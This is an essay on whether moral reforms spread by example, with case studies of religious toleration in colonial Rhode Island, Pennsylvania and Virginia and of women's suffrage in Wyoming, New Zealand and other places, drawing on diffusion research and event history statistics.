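Even when governments watch each other closely, Gilardi and Wasserfallen argue, they look at least as hard at whether a policy is popular as at whether it works. Their example is the ban on burqas in Ticino, the Italian-speaking canton of Switzerland, where almost the only people who wore them were rich tourists from the Middle East. In a popular vote, 65.4% supported the ban. Ticino doesn't usually lead Swiss politics, but politicians in other cantons quickly proposed similar laws and campaigners launched a national initiative, because they had learned from Ticino that the ban won votes.

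Gilardi and Wasserfallen say that people can reasonably disagree about the ban. They argue that this kind of learning can spread any popular policy, even one as harmful as the forced sterilisation laws of the early twentieth century.

What governments learn also depends on who is in office. Clouser McCann describes Gilardi's study of cuts to unemployment benefits, which found that right-wing governments paid more attention to how cuts elsewhere had affected elections, while left-wing governments paid more attention to the cuts' policy effects. Grumbach told Grossmann that American states copy policies that helped their own party's politicians win, and that he found almost no sign of states copying policies because those policies had helped the economy.

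This weakens the hope that trials will reveal which moral reforms are good. Pioneers still matter, though, because a politician who copies a popular law is responding to the place that passed it. If a reform's supporters are right but timid, other governments may most need proof that voters won't punish it.

### Five tests for the histories

The objections suggest questions to ask about any reform that seems to have spread by example. No single answer settles whether it did, because each sign of influence can have another cause.

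1. Did followers cite the pioneer? Debates and campaign leaflets can show that people knew what had happened elsewhere, but politicians also cite whatever helps their case. Gilardi and Wasserfallen describe how nearly all Swiss cantons cut or abolished inheritance taxes after the 1980s. The commonest argument by far was that wealthy residents would otherwise move to a cheaper canton. Marius Brülhart and Raphaël Parchet later found no sign that rich elderly people had moved in response to the tax.

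2. Did followers wait for results? A legislature that copies a law within months can't have learned much about its effects, though it may have learned how people voted. Clouser McCann takes from Volden's model a more exact sign of learning, which is that undecided governments become more likely to adopt the longer similar governments keep the policy.

3. Did followers copy the text? Shared wording is good evidence of contact, but the contact may be with somebody else. Magazinnik describes how the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group, wrote model bills for state legislators with little staff or experience. Two states with identical laws on voter identification may both have copied the council. A state that has studied another's experience carefully might also change the wording to fix what went wrong.

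4. Did ties to the pioneer matter once local conditions are controlled for? Researchers often use event history analysis, a statistical method that estimates what raises or lowers the chance of adoption in each period among places that have not yet adopted. If two places are equally rich, educated and religious, the one with closer ties to the pioneer should adopt sooner. The economists DellaVigna and Kim found that in the last two decades, having the same party in control predicted which American states adopted the same policies, even after allowing for voters' political preferences. But states run by the same party also hear from the same donors and lobbyists, so even this result could have a common cause.

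5. Did followers avoid the failures? This is the hardest sign to explain away, because isolated governments would go on repeating each other's mistakes, as the three provinces did. Batten School's *New Research Confirms States' Likelihood to Learn From One Another's Failures* reports Volden's finding that American states do learn from failures elsewhere, but only if they have highly professional legislatures. The difficulty for moral reforms is finding failures to study. Religious toleration, votes for women and same-sex marriage all spread widely, so their histories have plenty of successes to copy and few failures that anyone could have avoided.

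## Religious toleration in Rhode Island and Pennsylvania

Most European governments in the seventeenth century had an established church, which the law supported and favoured over its rivals. Even members of other churches might have to pay its clergy, and they could face fines, prison or worse for worshipping elsewhere. Most English colonies in America set up the same system. Teaching American History's *Pennsylvania* lists only Pennsylvania, Delaware, Rhode Island and possibly New Jersey as colonies that never did.

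Virginia's established church was the Church of England. Jefferson's *Notes on the State of Virginia* describes seventeenth-century laws that made it a crime for parents to refuse to have their children baptised and imposed the death penalty on Quakers who returned to the colony a third time. By the 1770s enforcement was milder. Neill's *The Disestablishment of Religion in Virginia* says that dissenters, the Protestants outside the official church, could practise their religion but still faced restrictions. Baptists who preached without the required licence risked fines, beatings and jail.

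### Two colonies without an official church

Massachusetts, which also had an official church, banished the minister Roger Williams, who wanted government to stay out of religion. He founded Providence in 1636. According to the encyclopedia entry *Rhode Island and Providence Plantations, Charter of*, the settlers' covenant was the first anywhere to exclude civil government from religious matters.

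Rhode Island's settlers called religious liberty an experiment, a word few lawmakers use for a moral reform. The royal charter of 1663, reproduced in full in Famous Trials' *Charter of Rhode Island and Providence Plantations*, repeats their request to "hold forth a lively experiment, that a most flourishing civil state may stand" with full religious liberty. King Charles II promised in the charter that nobody in the colony would suffer for "any differences in opinion in matters of religion" so long as they kept the peace.

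The king also explained that he could allow this because Rhode Island was so far away that he hoped the exception would not disturb England's religious uniformity. Three years earlier, in the Declaration of Breda, he had offered England liberty of conscience in very similar words, which RootsWeb reproduces. Parliament passed an Act of Uniformity instead. As with the secret ballot in Victoria, a colony tried an idea that had failed in England.

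In 1681 Charles II granted Pennsylvania to William Penn, a Quaker. Penn could have governed it with almost no limit on his authority, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Pa. Charter of Liberties* (2024), but his Frame of Government of 1682 created an elected assembly and council. The accompanying laws, reprinted in The Founders' Constitution as *Pennsylvania Charter of Liberty, Laws Agreed Upon in England, etc*, protected the worship of anyone who believed in one God and agreed to live peaceably. Under these laws, nobody had to attend or pay for any church.

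| | Rhode Island | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Official church | None | None |
| Freedom of worship | Anyone who kept the peace (1663) | Believers in one God who kept the peace (1682) |
| Voting and public office | Closed to Catholics from 1719 at the latest until 1783, and to Jews | Only for believers in Jesus Christ (1682) |

Penn's laws also banned stage plays, cards and dice, because he thought they encouraged "looseness, and irreligion". In 1701, the *Pennsylvania Charter of Liberties* made the promise of religious freedom permanent. The governor and six-sevenths of the assembly could together change other parts of the charter, but not that promise. The same article reserved public office for Christians.

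Rhode Island's promise was broader, and the colony broke it more openly. *Rhode Island*, another encyclopedia entry, reports that a book of laws published in 1719 barred Catholics from office, and that the state repealed the rule in 1783, after Catholic France had helped win the war against Britain. Aaron Lopez, a Jewish merchant in Newport, applied for naturalisation in the early 1760s. The legislators replied that neither he "nor any other of that religion" could vote or hold office, according to Loeb Jewish Portraits' *Aaron Lopez*. The colony's highest court then refused to naturalise him at all. One of its reasons, according to My Jewish Learning's *Aaron Lopez's Struggle for Citizenship*, was that Rhode Island had become too crowded to need more citizens. Newport Historical Society's *Aaron Lopez* records that Massachusetts, which still had its official church, naturalised him in 1762.

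Rhode Island and Pennsylvania tested whether a society could hold together without an official church. Neither gave people of every religion equal citizenship, so later advocates of it had no American example to cite.

### What outsiders saw in Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania quickly became famous. The French writer Voltaire, who never went there, wrote in his *Letters on the English* (1733) that Penn could boast of having brought the golden age to earth. Thirty years later, in his *Treatise on Tolerance*, he held up Philadelphia as an example that should shame intolerant nations. Voltaire was attacking the Catholic Church in France and had a strong reason to make Pennsylvania look perfect. His praise is good evidence that educated Europeans knew about the trial, but not of how it had gone.

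James Madison had better information, because he had studied at the College of New Jersey, now Princeton, and kept in touch with a college friend from Pennsylvania, William Bradford. In *James Madison to William Bradford*, written in January 1774, he complained that five or six men were in jail in a neighbouring Virginia county for publishing their religious views. He longed to breathe Pennsylvania's "free Air" again and expected it to "confirm" his principles. Bradford replied in *William Bradford to James Madison* that he could not remember Pennsylvania ever jailing anyone for religion.

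In April Madison credited this freedom with attracting foreign settlers to Pennsylvania, encouraging hard work, and helping trade and the arts flourish. He also said that at the last session of Virginia's legislature, opponents of toleration had told "incredible and extravagant stories" about the effects of religious enthusiasm among dissenters, and other members had believed them. A local trial can test predictions like these. But Madison already wanted toleration, and his word "confirm" suggests that Pennsylvania strengthened a belief he had formed for other reasons.

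### Jefferson's comparison

Thomas Jefferson turned the same example into a formal argument. In Query XVII of the *Notes*, which he wrote in 1780 and 1781, he pointed out that Pennsylvania and New York had long managed without an established church. The experiment was "new and doubtful when they made it", he wrote, and it had "answered beyond conception". His reasoning goes like this:

1. Pennsylvania and New York have no established church, and Virginia has had one.
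2. They hang no more criminals than Virginia does, religion is well supported there, and their religious harmony is unequalled.
3. They differ from every other nation in no other way.
4. Their harmony must therefore come from their tolerance.

Mill later named this the method of difference. If two cases are alike in everything but one, and the results differ, then that one thing made the difference. For two colonies it amounts to a sum:

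difference in results = effect of toleration + effect of everything else that differs

Jefferson was wrong to set the last term to zero. In the first national census, in 1790, officials counted about 293,000 enslaved people in Virginia, or 39% of its population, and fewer than 4,000 in Pennsylvania, or under 1%. Jefferson can't have overlooked slavery, because in Query XIV of the same book he discusses a plan to free the children of enslaved Virginians and send them to a colony of their own. The economies also differed, with tobacco plantations in Virginia and mostly family grain farms in Pennsylvania.

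Pennsylvania's settlers were also more likely than most people to live peacefully with religious freedom, because many had gone there for it. No church there had a secure majority. Voltaire thought that in England two religions would have cut each other's throats, but thirty could live in peace. If he was right, the variety of churches may have kept the peace in Pennsylvania, and it may have been part of the reason for the tolerant laws.

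The other steps in Jefferson's argument also have problems. Teaching American History lists New York among the colonies that did have an established church, with limited toleration. Only Christians could hold office in Pennsylvania, so he was wrong to call its tolerance "unbounded". Its harmony had limits too. After Presbyterian frontiersmen murdered twenty Conestoga people in December 1763 and then marched towards Philadelphia, Quakers and Presbyterians attacked each other in print for months.

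Defenders of official churches predicted that religion and public order would decay without such churches. Pennsylvania had gone without one for about a century and had plenty of both. That counts heavily against the prediction, even if toleration did nothing to cause the colony's success.

Pennsylvania may not have changed Jefferson's own mind. He tried to get a religious freedom law through the Virginia legislature in 1779, before he wrote the comparison. The passage shows how he hoped to persuade other people.

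### Why Virginia changed its law

A rival explanation is that Virginia's dissenters forced the change. Presbyterians and Baptists had been arriving in large numbers since the 1730s, and Jefferson thought two-thirds of Virginians were dissenters by the Revolution, though he gave no source. In 1776 the new state's Declaration of Rights said that everyone was equally entitled to the free exercise of religion. Madison had proposed that wording in place of a promise of "toleration", which he thought implied a privilege the government could withhold.

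Dissenters seized on it. Neill counts twelve petitions on religion to the legislature that autumn, at least eight of which demanded an end to the official church. The most popular had about 10,000 names. Its signers complained about church taxes and asked for equal liberty, without mentioning any other colony (Library of Virginia, *Petition of 10,000 Dissenters for Religious Freedom, 1776*). The legislature also needed dissenters to fight. Militiamen from Augusta County argued in a newspaper that every denomination was bearing the burden of the war and so deserved equal treatment. By the end of the year, the legislature had repealed the laws that punished religious opinions and suspended the clergy's public salaries.

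Another petition makes it harder to separate the effect of pressure from that of example, because it pressed legislators by citing other colonies. In *The Memorial of Hanover Presbytery* (Teaching American History), Virginia's Presbyterian leaders argued that official churches keep settlers away, and told legislators to look at "the rapid growth and improvement of the northern provinces". They wrote that Virginia had better soil, an earlier start and a better civil government, yet craftsmen had gone elsewhere for freedom of conscience.

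The Presbyterians made a cleverer comparison than Jefferson did. They admitted that the colonies differed in other ways, but claimed that those differences favoured Virginia. If so, the effect of toleration was even larger than the visible gap between the colonies. But they left out slavery, and a free craftsman might well have avoided a colony where he had to compete with enslaved workers.

The petition is also evidence of competition for settlers, since it asked Virginia to change its law to attract them. The Continental Congress used toleration in a similar way. In August 1776, hoping to persuade German soldiers to desert the British army, it praised the "wise policy" of protecting settlers "of whatever nation or religion", as quoted in the Library of Congress' *Today in History*. A legislature can want more craftsmen without caring whether toleration is just, but the settlers' choices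 are some evidence on that question, because they would have to live under the law.

Some of the pressure inside Virginia came from the tolerant colonies. Many Presbyterian families in its western counties had moved down from Pennsylvania, and several Presbyterian leaders, like Madison, had studied at the College of New Jersey. Neill also traces the Baptists' belief in separating church and state to English Baptists and to Roger Williams. If Pennsylvania and Rhode Island had never tolerated dissenters, Virginia might have had fewer of them to sign petitions. This influence is easy to miss because people who bring an idea with them when they move have no need to cite where it came from.

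Educated Virginians also had arguments for toleration that didn't rely on any colony's example. James Madison University's *Toward 'the free exercise of religion'* (2026) explains that the English philosopher John Locke held that government should concern itself only with worldly goods such as life, liberty and property. Jefferson made the same argument when he remarked that a neighbour's belief in twenty gods "neither picks my pocket nor breaks my leg". Locke published his *Letter Concerning Toleration* in 1689, too late to inspire either colony's founding laws, but Virginians had been able to read it for decades.

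The last fight began when conservatives proposed a new tax to support Christian teachers. Madison attacked it in *A Memorial and Remonstrance* (1785), partly by appealing to what "experience witnesseth" about official churches, and warned that the tax would drive people out of Virginia. So many others objected that the bill had no chance of passing by the time the legislature met. Madison then pushed through Jefferson's Statute for Establishing Religious Freedom in 1786.

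Virginia's record on the tests for influence is mixed. Virginians cited Pennsylvania after watching it for about ninety years, which was long enough to learn from its results. But independence determined the timing, because it broke the official church's tie to the Crown and gave dissenters something to bargain with. Pennsylvania had helped to show that life without an official church was safe, but Virginia didn't copy Penn's text. Jefferson's statute went further, saying that religious opinions should have no effect on a person's civil rights, while Pennsylvania still made its legislators declare a belief in God and the Bible.

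### Rhode Island as a bad example

Jefferson left Rhode Island out of his comparison, although it had gone without an official church for longer than Pennsylvania and fitted his description better than New York did. He may have done so on purpose, because Rhode Island had a terrible reputation. As early as 1657, two Dutch ministers in what is now New York compared it to a latrine.

The insults continued into the debates on the First Amendment. In August 1789 Benjamin Huntington of Connecticut worried that the amendment would stop congregations from collecting what their members owed them. *House of Representatives, Amendments to the Constitution*, in The Founders' Constitution, records that he reminded Congress that Rhode Island's charter allowed no official religion, and said sarcastically that its people were now enjoying "the blessed fruits of it". Rhode Island had not yet ratified the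 Constitution, so it had nobody in Congress to answer him.

Rhode Island prospered by the measures that Madison and Jefferson applied to Pennsylvania. EBSCO's *Colony of Rhode Island and Providence Plantations* describes a colony that thrived in the eighteenth century on fishing, farming and shipping, and that also took part in the slave trade. New Advent gives the colony's population as 7,181 in 1708 and 59,707 in 1774, an eightfold increase.

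Rhode Island's bad name had other sources. *Ratification of the Constitution by the States*, a documentary history, mentions that Massachusetts had banished the state's first English settlers, that in 1782 it was the only state to reject a tax Congress badly needed, and that it began a radical economic policy in 1786. That policy involved paper money, which creditors elsewhere saw as a kind of theft. None of this had much to do with religion. Huntington made Jefferson's mistake in reverse by blaming the church law for everything he disliked about Rhode Island.

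Size probably mattered as well. In 1790 Pennsylvania had about 434,000 people and Rhode Island about 69,000, so critics could more easily dismiss Rhode Island as an oddity. Penn had advertised his colony in several languages, and Philadelphia grew into the largest city in British America. Delegates to the Continental Congress from every member state spent time there and could see its many churches for themselves. By contrast, much of what New Englanders knew about Rhode Island came from the people who had driven out its founders.

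Rhode Island and Pennsylvania ran similar trials with similar results, but outsiders drew opposite conclusions from them. They seem to have judged the law partly by what they already thought of each colony. This complicates the idea that local trials reveal which reforms work.

### The First Amendment and the last official churches

The First Amendment, which the states ratified in 1791, is weaker evidence of influence than Virginia's statute. It barred only Congress from establishing a religion. Madison told the House that people feared one sect might come to dominate, or that two might combine and force everyone else to conform. A supporter of Connecticut's official church could share that fear, because a national church might have been a different one. States with different churches therefore had good reason to agree not to have a national church, regardless of what had happened in Pennsylvania.

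Madison also proposed that no state should infringe "the equal rights of conscience", and called this the most valuable amendment on the list. Thomas Tucker of South Carolina objected that Congress should leave the states alone. The House sided with Madison, but the Senate dropped the clause, and several New England states kept their church taxes for decades.

Being close to a pioneer does not seem to have sped up adoption. Massachusetts and Connecticut both border Rhode Island, yet Connecticut kept its official church until 1818 and Massachusetts until 1833. They may have been avoiding what they saw as a failure in Rhode Island, but it is at least as likely that their official churches had more support than Virginia's, which had lost many of its members and its tie to England.

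Massachusetts ended its church tax for a local reason. Each town's voters chose the minister their taxes supported, and in the early nineteenth century many towns chose Unitarians, who rejected the Trinity. In 1820 the state's highest court ruled that when a congregation split over such a choice, the parish, meaning all its taxpayers, kept the church property, even if most of the church's full members had left. Orthodox Congregationalists, who had defended the system for generations, were now losing buildings to people they considered heretics. Many joined the Baptists in opposing the tax, and voters abolished it in 1833, 197 years after Williams founded Providence.

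## Votes for women in Wyoming and New Zealand

Votes for women spread through 48 American states and territories and more than a hundred countries, nearly all with known dates. Researchers can therefore estimate statistically why some places acted before others, whereas historians of religious toleration have only a handful of colonies to compare. The earliest modern American date is 10 December 1869, when the governor of Wyoming Territory signed its women's suffrage law.

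### Why Wyoming went first

Western legislators had been discussing votes for women for fifteen years before Wyoming's bill passed. According to *Right Choice, Wrong Reasons*, bills failed in Washington Territory in 1854 and Nebraska Territory in 1856, and early in 1869 supporters in Dakota Territory fell one vote short. Many of Wyoming's legislators came from places where they could have heard the arguments. Wyoming was therefore first partly by luck, and if its bill had failed, another territory would probably have passed one within a few years.

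Nobody recorded what the legislators said in debate, so the evidence for their reasons comes from newspapers and later recollections. They hoped for publicity and new settlers, especially women, but they also had partisan motives. Democrats had won all 22 seats, while the governor, John Campbell, was a Republican appointed by President Grant. The Democrats hoped women would vote for them out of gratitude. Many also expected Campbell to veto the bill, which would embarrass the Republicans, who claimed to stand for equal voting rights.

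The deciding argument for some members was racial. The territory's attorney general had ruled that nobody could lose the vote because of race, and a Cheyenne newspaper later reported that "the clincher" had been resentment at Black and Chinese men voting when white women could not. William Bright, who introduced the bill, was one of the main people making this argument and had chaired a meeting for Democrats who opposed votes for Black men. Yet he also seems to have believed in the reform. At a women's rights convention in 1902 he denied that the bill had been a joke and said he had thought his wife "as good as any man". The same legislature also passed equal pay for women teachers and gave married women control of their own property, which makes it harder to believe that the bill was a joke.

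### One vote from repeal

As many as 1,000 women voted in September 1870. The first clear result hurt the Democrats, the party that had given them the vote, because a great many of the women voted Republican. In one early election in Laramie, 64 of the 93 women who voted chose the Republicans, according to Albany County Historical Society's *1869 Wyoming Suffrage Act Almost repealed in 1871*. In November 1871 the territory's House voted nine to three to repeal the suffrage law, with every Democrat present in favour, and the upper chamber, the Council, agreed by five votes to four.

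Campbell had opened that session by telling legislators that women had carried out their new duties with "as much tact, sound judgment, and good sense, as men". Although he was the Republican whom the Democrats had hoped to embarrass by passing the law, he vetoed its repeal. The House overrode him, but the Council got only five of the six votes it needed from its nine members, so the law stood.

The publicity motive also helped to protect women's suffrage. Stephen Downey, a Republican on the Council, argued that nothing had done more for Wyoming's reputation than giving women the vote. Repealing the reform after two years would have made that reputation much less valuable. One more vote for repeal would also have given opponents everywhere a useful example of a place that had tried votes for women and then rejected them.

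The law was in danger again when Wyoming applied to become a state. Congress had taken the vote from women in Utah Territory in 1887, and Wyoming's supporters feared that it would require Wyoming to end women's suffrage too. In 1890 the House of Representatives voted 139 to 127 to admit Wyoming with women's suffrage in its constitution.

### New Jersey's lost vote and New Zealand's new one

New Jersey had already tried women's suffrage and repealed it. Its constitution of 1776 gave the vote to inhabitants with £50 of property, without mentioning sex. Few wives qualified, because a married woman's property generally belonged to her husband, but widows and single women could vote and some did. In 1807 the legislature dropped the property requirement for white men who paid taxes, and barred women and Black men from voting. No other state had copied New Jersey in those 31 years, and New Jersey's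 women did not vote for president again until 1920.

New Zealand's suffrage campaign grew out of an American organisation, the Woman's Christian Temperance Union. Mary Leavitt, one of its travelling organisers, helped to set up branches there in 1885. The union wanted to restrict alcohol and thought women's votes would help. Kate Sheppard ran its suffrage campaign, which in 1893 collected nearly 32,000 signatures, from almost a quarter of the colony's adult European women. Parliament had narrowly rejected proposals for women's suffrage in 1878, 1879 and 1887.

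This time the bill passed the upper house by 20 votes to 18. Two members who opposed women's suffrage voted for it because they were angry with the premier, Richard Seddon, who had pressed another member to change sides. In New Zealand, as in Wyoming, some politicians supported the law mainly to embarrass a rival. About 109,000 women enrolled for the election that November, roughly a hundred times the number who voted in Wyoming in 1870.

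NZHistory's *First in the world* calls New Zealand the first self-governing country to give the vote to all adult women. The word "all" excludes the Isle of Man, which ran its own internal affairs and gave the vote to women with property in 1881. Women in the Cook Islands, a British protectorate and so not self-governing, got the vote a few days after New Zealand's women but went to the polls six weeks before them. South Australia gave women the vote in 1894 and also let them stand for its parliament, which New Zealand did not allow until 25 years later.

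### News from Wyoming

New Zealanders were reading about Wyoming long before they changed their own law. On 21 April 1879 the *Globe* ran an article headed "Female Suffrage in Wyoming", reprinting material that a clergyman, S. Edger, had sent to an Auckland newspaper. The article, held in the National Library of New Zealand's newspaper archive, Papers Past, opens by calling the previous ten years a "trial" and a "pronounced success", then quotes four witnesses.

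Wyoming's governor, John Hoyt, reported after inquiries across the territory that "the facts are almost wholly on the side of woman suffrage". He added that he had never questioned women's right to vote. J. W. Kingman, a former Wyoming judge, wrote in a Boston newspaper that women voted independently and that parties could no longer safely nominate a drunkard or a gambler. He had testified about Wyoming to a Massachusetts legislative committee three years earlier. Massachusetts was a likely state to follow Wyoming's example because it had an active suffrage movement and a legislature willing to listen, but women there did not get the full vote until 1920.

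Hoyt and Kingman were not neutral, and neither gave figures. More usefully, the editor of the *New York Observer*, which Edger's article describes as the most conservative newspaper in America, had asked a woman in Wyoming for information. She replied that elections were quiet and that women need not be "seriously demoralised" by meeting their husbands and brothers at the polls. Her reply was one person's opinion, but it contradicted a prediction that worried the *Observer*'s readers.

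The remaining source is the *Cheyenne Leader*, whose editor in 1871, Nathan Baker, had led the newspaper campaign for repeal and wrote that the law was "repugnant" to most refined women. By 1879 the *Leader* said that ten years' experience had proved women's suffrage a success. A change of editor could explain some of this shift, but an endorsement from the main hostile newspaper is still better evidence than one from a governor who had always been in favour.

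A more systematic report came in 1909, when the economist Helen Sumner published *Equal Suffrage*, a study of Colorado paid for by college suffragists in New York. Colorado had a large city and many more people than Wyoming, and women had been voting there since 1893. Sumner found that their votes had changed much less than either side had predicted. The next year the Australian Senate passed a resolution praising the results of women's suffrage and had it cabled to the British prime minister.

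### How much could a handful of women prove?

*The Nation*, a New York magazine, rejected Wyoming's evidence before any woman had voted there. In March 1870 it wrote that the territory's women were "but a handful", so their voting would "hardly shed much light on the general question". Braun and Kvasnicka (2011) quote this comment in a draft of their statistical study, *Men, Women, and the Ballot*, and their census figures give it some support.

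In 1870 the average western state or territory had 330 men aged 15 to 49 for every 100 women of that age. The northeastern average was 95. Suppose every adult could register. The growth in the electorate from letting women vote would be:

West: 100 / 330 ≈ 30%

Northeast: 100 / 95 ≈ 105%

Wyoming had six men for every woman, so giving women the vote would enlarge the electorate by only 17%. Women would make up a seventh of voters, so a New Yorker could not have learned from Wyoming what happens when women become half of all voters.

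But opponents made more than one kind of prediction. At New York's constitutional convention in 1894, a delegate warned that women's suffrage would increase "estrangement, separations, infidelity, and divorce". The effect of voting on a woman and her family doesn't depend on how many other women vote, so a few hundred married voters in Wyoming over 25 years were enough to show whether marriages collapsed. In November 1917, by contrast, a letter in *The New York Times* objected to adding 1.7 million untrained voters to New York's electorate in the middle of a war, and Wyoming's experience provided almost no evidence about that.

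The objection to Wyoming also became weaker as larger places gave women the vote. By 1917 a New Yorker could look at New Zealand, Australia, Finland and California, which had normal or nearly normal numbers of women. None of them was exactly like New York, but each made it harder to argue that the result depended on something peculiar to the frontier. A very small place that goes first may be most useful for persuading a slightly larger one to follow.

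### What the statistics found

A shortage of women may also be why the West went first. Men there gave up less power by sharing the vote and had more to gain from attracting women. To test this, Braun and Kvasnicka used event history analysis. They divided the years from 1869 to 1919 into five decades and followed 48 states and territories until each adopted or the period ended. Counting each place once per decade gave them 221 observations. Their model was:

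h = 1 − exp(−exp(α + βX))

Here h is the chance that a place adopts during the decade, α captures whatever affected the whole country in that period, and X is the number of men per 100 women. The number β shows how strongly X matters. In their simplest version β was 0.007, so each extra man per 100 women raised the rate of adoption by about 0.7%. The gap between the West and the Northeast in 1870 was 330 − 95 = 235, which gives:

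exp(0.007 × 235) = exp(1.645) ≈ 5.2

The western rate of adoption was therefore about 5.2 times the northeastern rate in each decade. When the chance of adoption is small, it rises by nearly the same factor, so a 2% chance becomes about 10%. The estimate is imprecise, since its standard error of 0.003 makes any multiple from about 1.3 to about 21 consistent with the data.

The pattern held without Wyoming. When Braun and Kvasnicka began their sample in 1880, which left out Wyoming and Utah, β rose to 0.024. It also stayed positive when they compared each place only with itself in other decades. New Mexico fits the pattern well, since it had nearly as many women as men in 1870 and was the last place in the West to let women vote. Utah also had an even balance but let women vote in 1870. Its Mormon leaders had a special reason to do so, which was to show the country that polygamy did not degrade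 women.

Braun and Kvasnicka found little support for some popular explanations. Being a territory had no significant effect, even though territories could change their voting rules by an ordinary law while most states had to amend their constitutions and hold a referendum. Being in the West made no clear difference either, once they allowed for the region's population and economy. This counts against the idea that frontier life made men more egalitarian, as does the fact that northeastern states gave married women property rights earlier.

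There is reason for some caution about these negative results. In 1870, eight of the eleven western jurisdictions were territories, compared with two of the 37 elsewhere. Being a territory, being in the West and having few women therefore nearly always went together. There were also only 29 adoptions, and 14 of them were partial, by a count from the draft's table. In Illinois, for example, women could vote for president but not for governor, and in Texas only in party primaries.

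In the published version, *Men, women, and the ballot*, Braun and Kvasnicka (2013) kept the main conclusion that a scarcity of women strongly promoted early adoption of women's suffrage. They still could not tell why. Men might have felt safer, or legislators might have been trying to attract women to the West.

Other researchers give more credit to the women who campaigned. In *How Movements Win* (2001), McCammon, Campbell and colleagues applied the same general method to the state movements. They found that suffragists won important voting rights in 29 states before 1920 partly because of "gendered opportunities", changes in relations between the sexes that made women more acceptable as voters. In *Forging the Franchise* (2018), Teele argues that politicians extended the vote when they expected to gain from it, and that a broad movement helped convince them. In her American chapter, *Remember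 the Ladies*, she credits large coalitions of women together with close competition in state legislatures.

Braun and Kvasnicka object that the West had no more suffrage organisation than other regions. They cite earlier research showing that membership was about as high in the South, where suffragists had the least success. Teele's account can explain this, because a single party controlled most of the South and its politicians had little need for new voters. In *Votes For Women*, Moehling and Thomasson (2020) reviewed the competing studies and concluded that no single theory explains the American history. That seems right, and the example of earlier adopters may also have had some effect.

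### Did the followers learn from the pioneers?

Followers certainly knew about the pioneers, which is the first of the five tests for influence. Humanities New York's *Winning the Vote* reproduces a February 1915 picture from *Puck*, an American humour magazine, that shows suffrage spreading from west to east. According to Helton's *Woman Suffrage in the West*, Carrie Chapman Catt, who led the largest national suffrage organisation, made a scrapbook page in honour of Wyoming's law. But Catt already supported suffrage, and we can't tell from her scrapbook whether Wyoming changed anyone's mind.

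The second test is whether followers waited for results. Utah's legislature did not, acting about nine weeks after Wyoming's and seven months before any woman in Wyoming had voted in a territorial election. Colorado, which borders Wyoming, waited 24 years, so its voters had plenty of time to see the results. But if good results were driving adoption, it should have sped up as they accumulated, and no American state adopted the reform between 1897 and 1909. *How the Vote Was Won*, a history of the western campaigns, connects the victories to political upheavals and to support from the Populist party in the 1890s and the Progressives after 1900. The book also points out that nobody knew how women would vote until they did, which gave cautious politicians a good reason to watch the first places to try it.

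The third test, copied wording, doesn't help here because many campaigns sought only to remove the word "male" from a state's list of voter qualifications, which they could do without a model from Wyoming.

Braun and Kvasnicka tried the fourth test directly by adding a variable for whether a neighbouring state or territory had already adopted the reform. Its coefficient was −5.19, which taken literally means that a neighbour's adoption cut the rate of adoption by more than 99%. But the standard error was 4.26, so the 95% range runs from almost no chance of adoption to about 24 times the usual rate. They were estimating 15 effects from 29 adoptions, and the result is too imprecise to show whether a neighbour's example had an effect.

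The model would also miss the most likely kind of influence, because it can detect only an example's effect on neighbouring states. People in Ohio learned about Wyoming from newspapers and national speakers. If that news somewhat raised the chances of adoption in every state at once, α would include that effect along with every other national trend.

The fifth test is whether followers avoided failures. Women lost the vote in two territories, but their voting had not visibly gone wrong in either. Utah's women lost it because Congress was fighting polygamy, and Washington Territory's lost it because a court ruled the law invalid.

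Governments that gave women the vote later often ran their own trial first. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, notes that many let women vote in local elections first, perhaps to see what they would do. Britain gave unmarried women who paid local taxes a municipal vote in 1869, the year Wyoming acted, so by 1918 members of Parliament had nearly fifty years of evidence from English towns. Some of them may have found this more convincing than the evidence from Wyoming.

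### From foreign example to world standard

Countries began adopting women's suffrage much faster at the end of the First World War. Oxford University Press' *How women really got the vote* (2019) counts seven countries that had given women the vote before 1918 and 20 before 1920. It is unlikely that studying New Zealand led 13 countries to act in the same two years. Empires had collapsed, and several of the 13, including Poland and Czechoslovakia, were new states writing their first election laws.

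The war mattered in America too. New York and Michigan both rejected women's suffrage in referendums before the United States joined the war and approved it in referendums afterward. Arnsbarger (2023) uses these votes to examine whether women's wartime jobs changed social attitudes. New York's votes were only two years apart, in 1915 and 1917, and Wyoming's record was hardly more impressive by the second vote.

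Teele sorts countries by how women came to vote. In about 44%, some men could vote first and women gained the right later through ordinary politics. In 28%, a colonial ruler or occupying power imposed women's suffrage, so no local majority had to choose it, although the imposing powers had usually tried it at home. Another 15% gave men and women the vote at the same time, and the remaining 14% mixed these routes, often after a dictatorship.

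In *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (1997), Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan analysed 133 countries from 1890 to 1990. They found that international influences came to matter more than before, and national conditions less, in whether a country gave women the vote. They concluded that women's suffrage had become a taken-for-granted part of being a nation-state. Paxton, Hughes and Green followed more than 150 countries in *The International Women's Movement and Women's Political Representation, 1893–2003*, and found that growing international pressure helped to explain women's political gains.

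According to Teele, every new constitution since 1950 that let men vote has let women vote on the same terms. World society theory would predict this pattern. Lawmakers writing a constitution in 1960 had no reason to check how women's suffrage had affected divorce rates in Wyoming.

Towns argues that activists' organisations and networks did more to promote women's suffrage across borders than governments or international bodies did. The National Park Service's *The Internationalist History of the US Suffrage Movement* describes how suffragists exchanged letters and strategies and held international conferences. The temperance union had brought a way of campaigning from America to New Zealand before any country had a national suffrage law to copy. Such networks could have spread the reform even without a successful pioneer, but campaigners would have had much less evidence to present.

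### Places that would not follow

Most attempts to extend the reform failed, despite good reports from Wyoming. Braun and Kvasnicka, citing Catt, report that between 1870 and 1910 suffragists ran 480 campaigns in 33 states and territories to have legislatures put the question to voters. These campaigns led to 17 referendums, and the men who voted approved women's suffrage in two of them.

In 19 states, mostly in the South and Northeast, women gained the vote only with the Nineteenth Amendment in 1920. Seven of these states had ratified the amendment by the time it took effect, and the rest of the country imposed it on the other twelve.

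The early states still played a large part in that outcome. By 1919, 15 states had given women full voting rights, so 30 of the 96 senators faced women voters. The Senate passed the amendment that June by 56 votes to 25, two more than the required two-thirds. Wyoming and the states that followed may have done more for women in Georgia by adding votes in Congress than by showing Georgia's legislators that the reform was harmless. Local trials can change a country this way without persuading the places that resist.

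Giving Swiss women the national vote required a referendum in which only men could vote. In February 1959 they rejected the change by two to one. But it won majorities in three French-speaking cantons, Vaud, Neuchâtel and Geneva, and all three gave women the vote in cantonal affairs by 1960. More cantons followed in the 1960s, and in 1971 about two-thirds of the men who voted approved women's suffrage nationally.

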